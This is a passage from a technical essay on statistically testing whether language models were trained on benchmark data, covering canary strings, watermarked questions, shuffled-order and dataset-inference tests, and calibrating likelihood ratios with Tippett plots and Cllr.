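The first row uses the shift from the running example. Even with a guaranteed false-positive rate of one in a thousand, a weakly memorized canary provides about as little evidence as the suspect question's score. The guarantee keeps the evaluator from underestimating how often unseen canaries rank first, but it has no effect on how well the model memorizes the canaries it was trained on.

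### How much repetition canaries need

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia appended the same random string to many documents and trained small language models on them. They compared each model's loss on that string with its loss on newly drawn random strings. Strings were easier to detect when they were longer or appeared in more documents, although the gains became small beyond about 200 documents. The signal weakened as training data was added, but it stayed strong if the model grew too.

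Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on hashes from the Stack Exchange websites. A hash is a random-looking string that a computer derives from a file. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data.

Smaller models may need much more repetition. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid artificial passages in books, much as mapmakers add a fictitious street to catch copyists. The passages were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long and appeared up to 1,000 times per book. The books were part of a 3-trillion-token corpus used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

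At 100 repetitions, none of the detectors worked. At 1,000 repetitions of a 100-token passage, the AUC reached 0.748. If the scores of seen and unseen passages follow normal curves of equal width, this AUC corresponds to a shift of about 0.94 standard deviations, and ranking first among 1,000 candidates would give a likelihood ratio of only about 15. Detection worked better on passages that were harder to predict, with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the easiest.

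The two results probably differ mostly because BLOOM is about 135 times larger than the other model. A benchmark could reach 500 repetitions by putting the same canary in each of 500 items, but a developer who removes repeated text would delete most of the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using near-copies instead, which a filter for exact duplicates would miss.

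More natural canaries are also harder to filter. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tests five kinds, including rare English words such as "vellichor" and invented technical phrases, and reports detection rates of 51% to 60%. The rank test can use such canaries only if the benchmark authors draw them at random from a written list. With 200 words on the list, the guaranteed false-positive rate for first place is one in 200, so the draw alone cannot justify a ratio above 200.

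A failed search for a canary is only weak evidence that the model did not see the benchmark. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) finds that recovery depends heavily on the text around the secret, and warns that a low risk under one extraction method does not establish a low risk under another. The developer may also have removed the canary from the training data but kept the benchmark questions.

### Canary strings in published benchmarks

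The best-known benchmark canary is a fixed hexadecimal string in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. It was meant to help developers find the files and leave them out of training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can nevertheless reproduce the string.

A model guessing 32 random hexadecimal digits would be right once in 16³² attempts, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. If these models had no search tool and the prompt didn't supply the string, they almost certainly trained on some text that contained it.

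A model can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string without having trained on BIG-bench questions, because other benchmarks copied the string into their own canaries and it also appears in blog posts about evaluation. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the canary that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. In the discussion of the follow-up post, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google filters out text containing benchmark questions, with or without the canary. A model trained that way could learn the string from a blog post without seeing any benchmark questions.

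Suppose that 90% of models trained on the questions can reproduce the canary string, and 50% of models that saw it only elsewhere can too. If a model is known to have seen the string in one place or the other, reproducing it favors training on the questions by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Reproducing the benchmark's own content is much better evidence. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of code for four of 19 tasks.

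A canary meant as evidence should be different from the one meant for filtering. Benchmark creators could give each benchmark its own random string, avoid discussing it, and deposit a record of the draw with an independent party. Otherwise, an accused developer could object that the creators chose the "random" string after seeing how the model ranked the candidate strings.

### Watermarked benchmarks

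A watermark spreads the random signal over the wording of the questions, so deleting a single string doesn't remove it. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had a language model reword each question. At every step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determined a random "green" half of the vocabulary, and the system raised the probability of green tokens. One reworded question contained 73% green tokens instead of the 50% expected without a watermark.

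To test a suspect model, the evaluator feeds it the published questions and records the token to which the model assigns the highest probability at each position. A model that never trained on the questions should predict green tokens about half the time, because its predictions don't depend on the key, while a model that memorized the wording will predict them slightly more often. In one experiment, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, which is 13 standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance.

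Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and replaced some training batches with ones containing all the watermarked questions. They report these p-values and accuracy gains, in percentage points:

| Contaminated batches | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 0.000002 (+5.1) |
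| 8 | 0.000003 (+9.5) | 0.00003 (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test detected every gain above 4 points. It was less certain about the smallest gain, on ARC-Challenge, which also had the least text.

Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on the benchmark. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, because a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model did not train on it. If the test statistic is normally distributed with the same variance whether or not the model trained on the benchmark, even a p-value of 0.000002 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 40,000 in favor of training.

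The method needs the model's predictions at every position, so it requires the weights or the developer's cooperation. It loses power if the suspect model splits text into different tokens. A developer can also evade it by rewording the questions or by training only on the answers. Rewording also damages some questions, particularly in mathematics.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) combines watermarks with private alternatives. The authors of a benchmark generate several rewordings of each question with different keys, publish one version and withhold the rest. The evaluator then computes, for each question,

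d = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

and tests whether the average *d* is below zero. Comparing versions of the same question removes most of the variation in difficulty. All the versions come from the same process, so they also pass the kind of text-only check that catches badly matched pools. A simple word-based classifier could not tell versions with different keys apart, although it easily distinguished human-written questions from rewordings on four of five benchmarks.

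Rastogi and colleagues further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four watermarked benchmarks, each question appearing once. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 for MMLU to 0.000007 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary single-item detectors had AUCs of about 0.5 on the same data, so the signal was detectable only across many questions. For a model that had not trained on the benchmarks, the p-values were between 0.31 and 0.54.

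Their p-values rely on a t-test, which treats the questions as independent, rather than on the rank test's guarantee. The group made one random draw per benchmark to choose which version to publish. With five private versions, that draw alone could not guarantee a false-positive rate below one in six. Drawing separately for each question would give a far stronger guarantee, because 500 questions with two versions each allow 2⁵⁰⁰ possible releases.

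### The ceiling set by procedural errors

A tiny match probability shows only that a coincidental match is unlikely. A forensic laboratory may still swap two samples or misread a result. In 1993, a jury in Tulsa convicted Timothy Durham of rape after a laboratory reported a DNA match, although eleven witnesses had placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA from the attacker's and had mistaken the mixture for one man's profile. Later tests excluded Durham, and he left prison in 1997.

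Three forensic statisticians worked out in 2003 what such errors do to the likelihood ratio. If the suspect is not the source, a laboratory can still report a match in two ways. The profiles may really match by coincidence, with probability *m*. Or they may differ, with probability 1 − *m*, and the laboratory reports a match by mistake, with probability *e*. If the laboratory always reports true matches, then

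LR = 1 / (m + e × (1 − m))

If the match probability is one in a billion and the error rate is one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000. Reducing the match probability to one in a trillion would leave it at about 1,000, because the error rate limits how high the ratio can go.

The same ceiling applies to reproduced text, canaries and watermarks. An evaluator may leave a search tool on, include the answer in a prompt, mix up the published and private strings, or rely on a judge that reports a false match. If such errors produce false matches in 1% of tests on unseen items, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, even when a model reproduces a hundred-line patch perfectly.

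The evaluator can estimate the error rate by running the complete procedure on newly written items that no model has seen, without telling the judges which items these are. If 300 such items produce no false matches, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, so the test would not support a likelihood ratio above 100. OpenAI's audit would need a test like this before its reproductions could support likelihood ratios in the thousands.

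## Combining many items into a verdict on the benchmark

The suspect question's likelihood ratio is only 2.9, but the benchmark has 499 other questions. If the model trained on the whole benchmark, most of them should score slightly higher than if it had not seen them. Those 500 slight differences can add up to strong evidence, but an error in the comparison adds up in the same way.

### How weak evidence adds up

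In the running example, the two curves are shifted by *d* = 0.36, and the logarithm of a seen question's likelihood ratio averages *d*²/2, or about 0.065. This corresponds to a ratio of 1.07, which is almost no evidence. But if the questions are independent, their ratios multiply and the logarithms add. Over 500 seen questions the sum averages 32.4, which corresponds to a combined ratio of e^32.4, or about 100 trillion.

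Individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, but the average of 500 independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. A shift of 0.36 in the average is therefore about eight standard deviations.

This product only compares two extremes, that the model saw all 500 questions or none of them. Suppose it saw 50. The 450 unseen questions would then pull the product down to about 1 in 180 billion, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the benchmark is clean. To test whether the model saw a fraction α of the questions, the evaluator should replace each question's ratio with

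1 − α + α × LR

because a randomly chosen question has only a probability α of being a seen one. For an exposed fraction of 10%, the suspect question contributes a factor of 1.19 instead of 2.9. If the model did see 50 of the questions, the product of these factors would typically be only about 1.4.

### Why multiplying ratios is dangerous

Suppose each log ratio is too high by 0.05, so that a ratio of 1.02 comes out as 1.07. This error would be hard to notice in a single question. Over 500 questions, the errors in the log ratios add up to 25, which makes the combined ratio too large by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

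A small mismatch between the pools is enough to cause this. If the benchmark's questions are slightly more predictable than the comparison questions, so that they would score 0.14 standard deviations higher even if the model had seen neither, each log ratio rises by 0.36 × 0.14, or 0.05. Two pools that far apart have an AUC of about 0.54, and an evaluator with 500 questions in each pool could easily miss the difference.

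Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the questions are independent. If the benchmark contains five near-copies of the suspect question, they will probably all score high for the same reason. Multiplying their ratios gives 2.9⁵, or about 205, although the four extra copies add almost no information. Similarly, asking the model the same question 100 times only measures its behaviour on that question more precisely. Shihab and colleagues therefore treat everything measured on one item as a single outcome, and count near-duplicates and paraphrases as part of the item they came from.

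A standard formula shows how much dependence costs. If *n* questions come in groups of *k*, and scores within a group have a correlation of *c*, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent questions. For 500 questions written from 100 templates, with five per template and a correlation of 0.5, this is only about 167.

Dataset-level tests compare averages or ranks instead of multiplying ratios, and estimate from the data how much these averages or ranks vary by chance. Four of the best-known tests differ mainly in what they compare the benchmark with.

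### Published order and shuffled order

The files of a benchmark list its items in a particular order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, but a model that never saw it has no reason to prefer that order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
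2. Shuffle the items many times and compute the log probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that score at least as high as the published one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

The null hypothesis is that the model is statistically independent of the dataset. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means every order of the items was equally likely before publication. Benchmark authors can guarantee this by shuffling the items at random before they release the file.

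This design does not require finding a separate set of items for comparison. The same questions appear on both sides, so their difficulty, topic and date cannot explain the difference.

With 99 shuffles, though, the p-value can never be lower than 0.01. Oren and colleagues developed another version of the test that splits the file into blocks of neighbouring items, usually 50 blocks. In each block, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. A t-test checks whether the average difference is above zero. The t-test can produce much smaller p-values, but it relies on a large-sample approximation and assumes that the items are independent.

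To find out how much exposure the test needs, the group trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and added ten test sets as canaries. Most of the sets had about 1,000 items. The block version detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, but missed all three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four. The model and training corpus in this 2023 work were small by current standards, so the threshold may be different for today's models.

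The test only detects training on the items in their published order. Shuffling the questions individually into a post-training set removes the signal, and so does training on paraphrases.

Existing benchmarks may also violate exchangeability, for example by numbering their items or placing duplicates together. Oren and colleagues checked for this by running the test on models that could not have seen the benchmark. For MMLU, they used GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers. The test flagged one or both models on 14 of MMLU's 57 files, so the group excluded those files.

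Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) show why such controls matter in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*. They tested models on questions about medical images. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002, but BLIP-2, a general model with no documented training on medical questions, had one of 0.0016. The researchers attribute both results to the way PathVQA groups questions by source slide. On SLAKE-En, a set of radiology questions, Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005, while the two control models had p-values of 0.31 and 0.97.

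The SLAKE-En result is decent evidence of exposure, but the controls leave some doubt. The second control model, InstructBLIP, had a p-value of 1.0 on PathVQA, so the group would have missed the problem with that benchmark's order if it had used only that control. The group also sorted the questions by a hash of their identifiers, and the signal disappeared on both benchmarks. This doesn't distinguish exposure from a quirk of the published order, because the signal would disappear in either case.

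### Suspect items and unseen items

Dataset inference compares the detector scores of a suspect set with those of an unseen set. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, use the example of an author who suspects that a model trained on a published book and still has unpublished drafts of its chapters. The procedure is:

1. Split the suspect and unseen texts into two halves each.
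2. On the first halves, compute many detector scores for every text, and fit a linear model that learns which combination best separates the suspect texts from the unseen ones.
3. On the second halves, compute the combined score and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average.

The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect set. The main assumption is that the suspect set and the unseen set are independent samples from the same distribution. The unseen set must also be private, so that nobody could have trained on it.

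Maini and colleagues combined 52 detector scores in a linear model because no single detector worked on every kind of text. They fitted the model on one half of the texts and tested it on the other, so that chance differences in the first half would not count as evidence of training. On the Pythia models, the method gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile when they compared 1,000 training texts with 1,000 validation texts. More than half of the parts needed only about 100 texts.

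They repeated the split ten times and combined the p-values with the formula

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, because the ten tests reuse the same texts and so are not independent evidence. This rule is cautious, since the combined value is never below the largest individual one, and it makes false alarms rare. Ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999, which helps explain why the group saw no false positives when it compared two unseen sets.

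The method does not protect against badly matched sets. With 500 questions on each side, the mismatch of 0.14 standard deviations from the earlier example would typically give a p-value of about 0.014 even if the model had seen none of the questions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, warn that even the training and test splits of the same benchmark can differ enough to cause false positives. The Pile experiments are also vulnerable to this, because the Pile's official training and validation parts were cleaned differently.

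Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to remove the need for private drafts. It trains a small language model on part of the suspect data, then uses it to write new endings for the remaining texts, which serve as the unseen set. One classifier tries to separate real endings from synthetic ones using only the text, and a second uses both the text and the detector scores. The null hypothesis is that the detector scores add no information beyond the text, so the test includes the text-only check. The synthetic texts must be realistic, however, and Zarzecki and colleagues found that 2,000 texts were too few to train a good generator.

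These methods need token probabilities, but *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) introduces *CatShift*, which needs only generated text. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on one part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change tends to be larger if the model has already trained on the dataset. The vendor must still let customers fine-tune the model.

### Original questions and rewrites

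An evaluator without unseen questions can have a language model rewrite the benchmark. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, pair each question with a rewritten version and compare the model's confidence on the two:

1. Have the tested model answer the original question and the rewrite.
2. After each answer, ask the model whether it is correct, and record the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.
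3. For each pair, subtract the confidence on the rewrite from the confidence on the original, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

The null hypothesis is that the model is no more confident on the originals than on the rewrites. To interpret a rejection as contamination, the evaluator has to assume that the two versions come from the same distribution and are equally difficult.

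The group tested this by training two 7-billion-parameter chat models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from a benchmark newer than either model. The p-values for these questions were 0.00000006 and 0.0002. For 400 questions left out of training, they were 0.92 and 0.75. With only 100 of the trained questions, the test still gave p-values of 0.02 and 0.001.

These controls show that the rewrites did not lower confidence much on that benchmark, but rewrites might do so on others. If a rewrite is clumsy or leaves out a detail, the model would be less confident for reasons unrelated to training. When the group tested ten public models on six popular benchmarks, 24 of the 60 p-values were below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about three. Either widespread contamination or flawed rewrites would explain this, and the group could not tell which was responsible without a record of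 the training data.

Any effect of exposure on the rewrites also narrows the difference, which makes contamination harder to find.

### Inflated scores

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, test whether a benchmark score is higher than the model's performance elsewhere would predict. They define contamination as inflated performance that does not generalise, whether or not the model trained on the items. The method works as follows:

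1. Choose a reference benchmark, such as a rewritten version of the original, newly generated questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same skill.
2. Score a set of other models on both benchmarks, and fit a smooth curve that predicts the original score from the reference score. (The group used 20 models and a random guesser.)
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's score on the original benchmark, and subtract the prediction from its actual score.
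4. Resample the models and questions many times to see how much this excess varies by chance.

In the group's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, 35 points higher than predicted.

The null hypothesis is that the excess is no larger than a chosen threshold, usually zero. The main assumption is that the other models show how the two scores are normally related. If some of them are contaminated too, the curve will predict a higher score, which usually makes the test less likely to reject the null hypothesis.

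ConStat needs only the model's answers, and someone choosing a model will often find its estimate of the excess more useful than a verdict on exposure. But it tests the effect hypothesis, not the text or item hypothesis. A model that trained on every item can pass if its score didn't rise. A model can also fail without having seen any items, for example if its developer kept choosing the version with the best score on that benchmark.

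Some inflation also carries over to the reference benchmark. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, accuracy rose about as much on the half left out of training as on the half included. If the left-out half had served as the reference benchmark, ConStat would have found little or no excess.

### Converting p-values into likelihood ratios

All four tests produce p-values, not likelihood ratios. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, give an upper bound on the corresponding likelihood ratio:

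LR ≤ 1 / (−e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e (about 0.37)

When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. When the null is false, small p-values become more common. A simple family of density curves with this property is ξ × p^(ξ − 1), with ξ between 0 and 1. Because the density under the null is 1, the height of the curve at the observed p-value is the likelihood ratio. Setting ξ to −1 / ln p, the value that most favours exposure, gives the bound.

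| p-value | Largest likelihood ratio under the bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 53 |
| 0.0001 | 400 |

Maini and colleagues count any p-value below 0.1 as a detection. A result just under that threshold is very weak evidence, but many of their p-values were far smaller, some below 10⁻³⁰.

The bound depends on the assumed family of curves. For a p-value of 0.001, two normal curves about 3 standard deviations apart give a ratio of 118, more than twice the 53 in the table. An evaluator could justify 118 only by knowing beforehand that exposure shifts scores by that amount, and without that knowledge the bound is a sensible limit.

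The ratio also applies only to the hypotheses that the test compares. If clumsy rewrites caused a PaCoST p-value of 0.001, a ratio of 53 in favour of "more confident on the originals" is little evidence that the model saw the originals during training.

### The smallest exposed fraction a test can find

A test can also miss contamination when the model saw only part of the benchmark. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) excludes cases where a model trained on fewer than half of the samples, arguing that they are unsuitable for dataset inference. Shihab and colleagues instead calculate the smallest fraction a test can detect.

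Suppose the model saw a fraction α of *m* independent questions, and exposure raises a question's score by *d* standard deviations. The average score then rises by α × *d*, while its standard deviation is 1/√*m*. The signal, measured in standard deviations of the average, is therefore

α × d × √m

A test with a 5% false-positive rate flags averages more than 1.645 standard deviations above the unseen mean. For 80% power, which means detecting real exposure 80% of the time, the signal has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher. The smallest detectable fraction is then

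α = 2.486 / (d × √m)

In the running example, this is 2.486 / (0.36 × √500), or about 31%. To detect an exposed fraction of 10%, the evaluator would need about 4,800 questions, nearly ten times as many as the benchmark contains.

A cleverer way of combining the same scores would hardly help. Shihab and colleagues prove a limit for every possible test, using a measure of separability, ρ. Its square is the average of (LR − 1)² among unseen items. The proof has four steps:

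1. For one item, the likelihood ratio for "a fraction α was seen" against "none was seen" is 1 + α × (LR − 1).
2. Among unseen items, this ratio averages 1, and its square averages 1 + α²ρ².
3. For *m* independent items, the square of the combined ratio averages (1 + α²ρ²)^m.
4. If that number is close to 1, the combined ratio is nearly always close to 1 too, and no test can reliably tell the hypotheses apart. The power is at most the false-positive rate plus ½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

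The limit therefore depends on α × ρ × √*m*. For the running example's curves, ρ is about 0.37, almost the same as *d*. If the model saw 50 of the 500 questions, the formula limits the power of any test to 55%. A closer approximation gives the best possible test a power of about 21%, and averaging the scores already achieves 20%.

A better detector would help more. With 500 questions, detecting that 10% were exposed would require a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations between the scores of exposed and unexposed questions, or an AUC of about 0.78.

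More questions help only if the exposed fraction stays the same. Fifty exposed questions produce half as much signal in a benchmark of 2,000 as in a benchmark of 500, because the extra clean questions dilute it.

The 31% also holds only if the evaluator knows the average score of unseen questions exactly. If the evaluator estimates this average from 500 comparison questions, the smallest detectable fraction rises to 44%. If the average is known exactly but the benchmark's questions come from 100 templates, as in the earlier example, the fraction rises to 53%.

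### The formula in practice

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on models with at most 410 million parameters, using the nine combinations of model and text that had passed their text-only check. For each combination, they used the formula to calculate how many items an audit would need to detect an exposed fraction of 20% with 80% power.

The formula underestimated the number of items needed in all nine cases. Its estimates ranged from 14 to 72 items, and the actual power was between 1% and 74%. In the typical case, the estimate was 59% of the number the test needed. The case with 1% power also had a problem with the detector, which looked best on the calibration data but did not work on the audit data.

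The shortfall most likely arose because the normal approximation is poor for so few items and because the group's permutation test was stricter than its nominal 5% false-positive rate implies. The group did not test these explanations separately. Error in the approximation should affect the running example's estimate of 4,800 questions less, because the approximation improves with more items, but the estimate still depends on the assumed shift of 0.36.

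The group's alternative is to simulate the planned test. The evaluator repeatedly draws seen and unseen scores from calibration data, mixes them in the suspected proportion, runs the test, and increases the number of items until the test succeeds often enough. This method gave no number in the 1% case. In the other eight cases, the power was between 79% and 92%, and the typical recommended number of items was 36% higher than necessary. Because the simulation needs seen items, it is rarely an option for a commercial model.

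They also derived a guaranteed lower bound on the exposed fraction. For scores between 0 and 1, the idea is to divide

(average benchmark score − average unseen score) − margins of error

by

(average seen score − average unseen score) + margins of error

and to report zero if the result is negative. The bound exceeds the true fraction at most 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the score distributions.

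In practice, the bound was never positive. With 512 audited items and 250 unseen comparison items, the margins in the upper expression add up to about 0.17. The seen and unseen averages differed by only 0.11 to 0.26, so an exposed fraction of 20% would raise the benchmark average by at most about 0.05. To certify an exposed fraction of 10% to 20%, the group would have needed 3,500 to 79,000 items in each pool. Although a positive bound would be trustworthy, a bound of zero is uninformative at these sizes.

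### What a negative result is worth

For a test with a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − power) / 0.95. If the unseen average is known exactly, the running example gives:

| Exposed fraction | Questions seen | Power | Ratio for a positive result | Ratio for a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 7% | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 50 | 20% | 4 | 0.84 |
| 31% | 155 | 80% | 16 | 0.21 |
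| 50% | 250 | 99% | 20 | 0.01 |

A negative result is strong evidence against the model having seen half of the benchmark, but almost no evidence against it having seen only ten questions, which could include the suspect one.

The table is also based on a form of exposure that raises scores by 0.36 standard deviations, but the effect can vary widely with the form. Shihab and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on items from SQuAD, four copies of each, and compared its scores with those of a model that had the same extra training without those items. Exact copies raised scores by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70, and copies with shuffled words by 0.44. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect. If a model saw only the answers, *d* would be close to zero, and this kind of test would find nothing however many questions the benchmark had.

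Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in most of the public models they tested. Because their canary experiment had detected test sets that appeared a few times, they concluded that these models were unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. That conclusion applies only to copies in the published order, and it depends on the public models memorising about as well as the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the experiment.

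## Testing whether likelihood ratios are calibrated

The reliability of the suspect question's ratio of 2.9 depends on the two curves used to calculate it. An evaluator can check a method for calculating such ratios by running it on items whose status is known and comparing the results with the truth. Forensic scientists call this validation. Many of their tools for it come from voice comparison, where software assesses whether two recordings are of the same speaker.

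### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a method's ability to rank seen items above unseen ones. Calibration is whether the ratios have the right magnitude. Each value should occur that many times as often for seen items as for unseen ones, so a ratio of 100 should occur 100 times as often. The AUC measures only discrimination, not calibration, as *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) points out.

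A detector can therefore discriminate as well as before and still give badly wrong ratios. Suppose the evaluator in the running example had estimated the effect of exposure from an open model that trained on each question many times, and found a shift of 1 standard deviation instead of 0.36. The suspect question's log ratio would be 1 × 3.09 − 1²/2 = 2.59, a ratio of 13. The ranking of questions would not change, so the AUC would still be 0.60, but the suspect question's ratio would be more than four times its correct value.

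The reverse is also possible. A method that gives every item a ratio of 1 is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything.

### Tippett plots and misleading evidence

A Tippett plot shows all the likelihood ratios from a validation test, with the logarithm of the ratio on the horizontal axis. The curve that rises to the right shows the share of seen items with a ratio at or below each value, and the curve that rises to the left shows the share of unseen items with a ratio at or above each value. The further apart the curves are, the better the method distinguishes seen items from unseen ones.

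*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of bias that the plot can reveal. A shift makes all the ratios too high or all too low, so both curves sit too far to one side. A scaling error puts all the ratios too far from 1, which makes the curves too shallow, or too close to 1, which makes them too steep.

The curves also give the rates of misleading evidence: the share of seen items with a ratio below 1 and the share of unseen items with a ratio above 1. In the running example, both rates are 43% when the evaluator uses the correct shift. These rates are high because the detector is weak, not because the ratios are wrong. With the wrong shift of 1, the rates are 56% for seen questions and 31% for unseen ones. More than half of the seen questions would then appear unseen, a clear sign of bias.

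A better detector produces misleading likelihood ratios much less often. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* reports misleading ratios for 6.9% of fake images and 9.2% of real ones. But these rates count a misleading ratio of 2 the same as one of 1,000, so they can't show whether the ratios are too large.

Morrison and colleagues also use the plot to check the likelihood ratio from the case. If the validation ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case's ratio was 10,000, they would suspect a mistake, such as comparison data from the wrong population. The suspect question passes this check because a test with a few thousand questions would include some with ratios above 2.9.

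### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

In 2006, the speech researchers Brümmer and du Preez proposed a single number for the quality of a set of ratios, the log-likelihood-ratio cost or Cllr. Each item gets a cost that depends on its ratio and its true status:

Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over seen items + average of log₂(1 + LR) over unseen items)

A large ratio costs almost nothing for a seen item and a lot for an unseen one. Here is a test with only four items:

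| Item | Reported ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 7 | log₂(1 + 1/7) = 0.19 |
| Seen | 1 | log₂(1 + 1) = 1 |
| Unseen | 3 | log₂(1 + 3) = 2 |
| Unseen | 1/3 | log₂(1 + 1/3) = 0.42 |

The penalties average 0.60 for the seen items and 1.21 for the unseen ones, so the Cllr is 0.90. If the misleading ratio of 3 were 31 instead, its penalty would rise to 5 and the Cllr to 1.65. A ratio of 0 for a seen item would make the Cllr infinite, which is another reason to cap ratios at both ends.

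A perfect method has a Cllr of 0, and a method that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. At even prior odds, an evaluator who knows nothing about an item's status lacks one bit of information, and Cllr measures how many bits are still missing after the evaluator sees the ratio. With the correct shift, the detector in the running example has a Cllr of 0.977, so it supplies about a fortieth of a bit per question. With the wrong shift, its Cllr is 1.053, and the evaluator would do better to ignore it.

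### Separating the two losses

A high Cllr can come from poor discrimination, poor calibration or both. To separate them, an evaluator replaces the ratios with the best possible ones that keep the items in the same order, and calculates the Cllr again. Whatever cost remains is the discrimination loss, and the difference between the two figures is the calibration loss. The technique for finding the best ratios is a form of isotonic regression called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

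1. Sort the test items by their ratios, lowest first, and give each seen item the value 1 and each unseen item the value 0.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, pool the two and replace both with their average.
3. Keep pooling neighbouring groups until the values never fall.
4. Treat each value as the probability that the item was seen, convert it to odds, and divide by the number of seen items over the number of unseen ones.

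In the four-item test, the sorted values are 0, 1, 0, 1. The middle two are in the wrong order, so each becomes ½. The new ratios are 0, 1, 1 and infinity, with losses of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The discrimination loss is the average of these four losses, 0.50, and the calibration loss is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. For the running example with the wrong shift and a very large test set, the discrimination loss would be 0.977 and the calibration loss 0.076.

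*The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2013) proved that no other likelihood ratios that rank the items in the same order can score better than the algorithm's, whatever the prior odds and whichever proper scoring rule the evaluator uses. (A proper scoring rule is a penalty that people can minimise only by reporting what they believe.) The result holds only for the items whose true labels the algorithm used. With few test items, the algorithm fits chance patterns in the sample, which makes discrimination look better than it is and calibration look worse.

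The infinite ratio in the four-item test also shows why the algorithm is risky to use in an actual case. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) found in simulations that the algorithm's ratios were closer to the true values than those from kernel densities. The paper still advises caution and suggests a more stable method may be preferable.

The Cllr assumes even prior odds, so a system with a good Cllr can still perform badly at other odds. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) tested a system for comparing glass fragments that had an excellent Cllr of 0.0225, about 30% of which came from calibration error. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000 or lower, the system did worse than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1. When nearly all benchmark items are unseen, a few large misleading ratios can outweigh everything the method gets right.

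An evaluator with a base rate of 2% should therefore repeat the calculation at that rate. Every ratio is multiplied by the prior odds of 1 to 49 before its penalty is calculated, then the seen average is weighted by 2% and the unseen average by 98%. Forensic scientists call the result the empirical cross-entropy. Always reporting a ratio of 1, which carries no information, gives 0.141 bits at this base rate. The ratios based on the wrong shift give 0.145, so they do worse here too.

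### Recalibration

Poor discrimination requires a better detector, but an evaluator can often repair poor calibration with a straight line:

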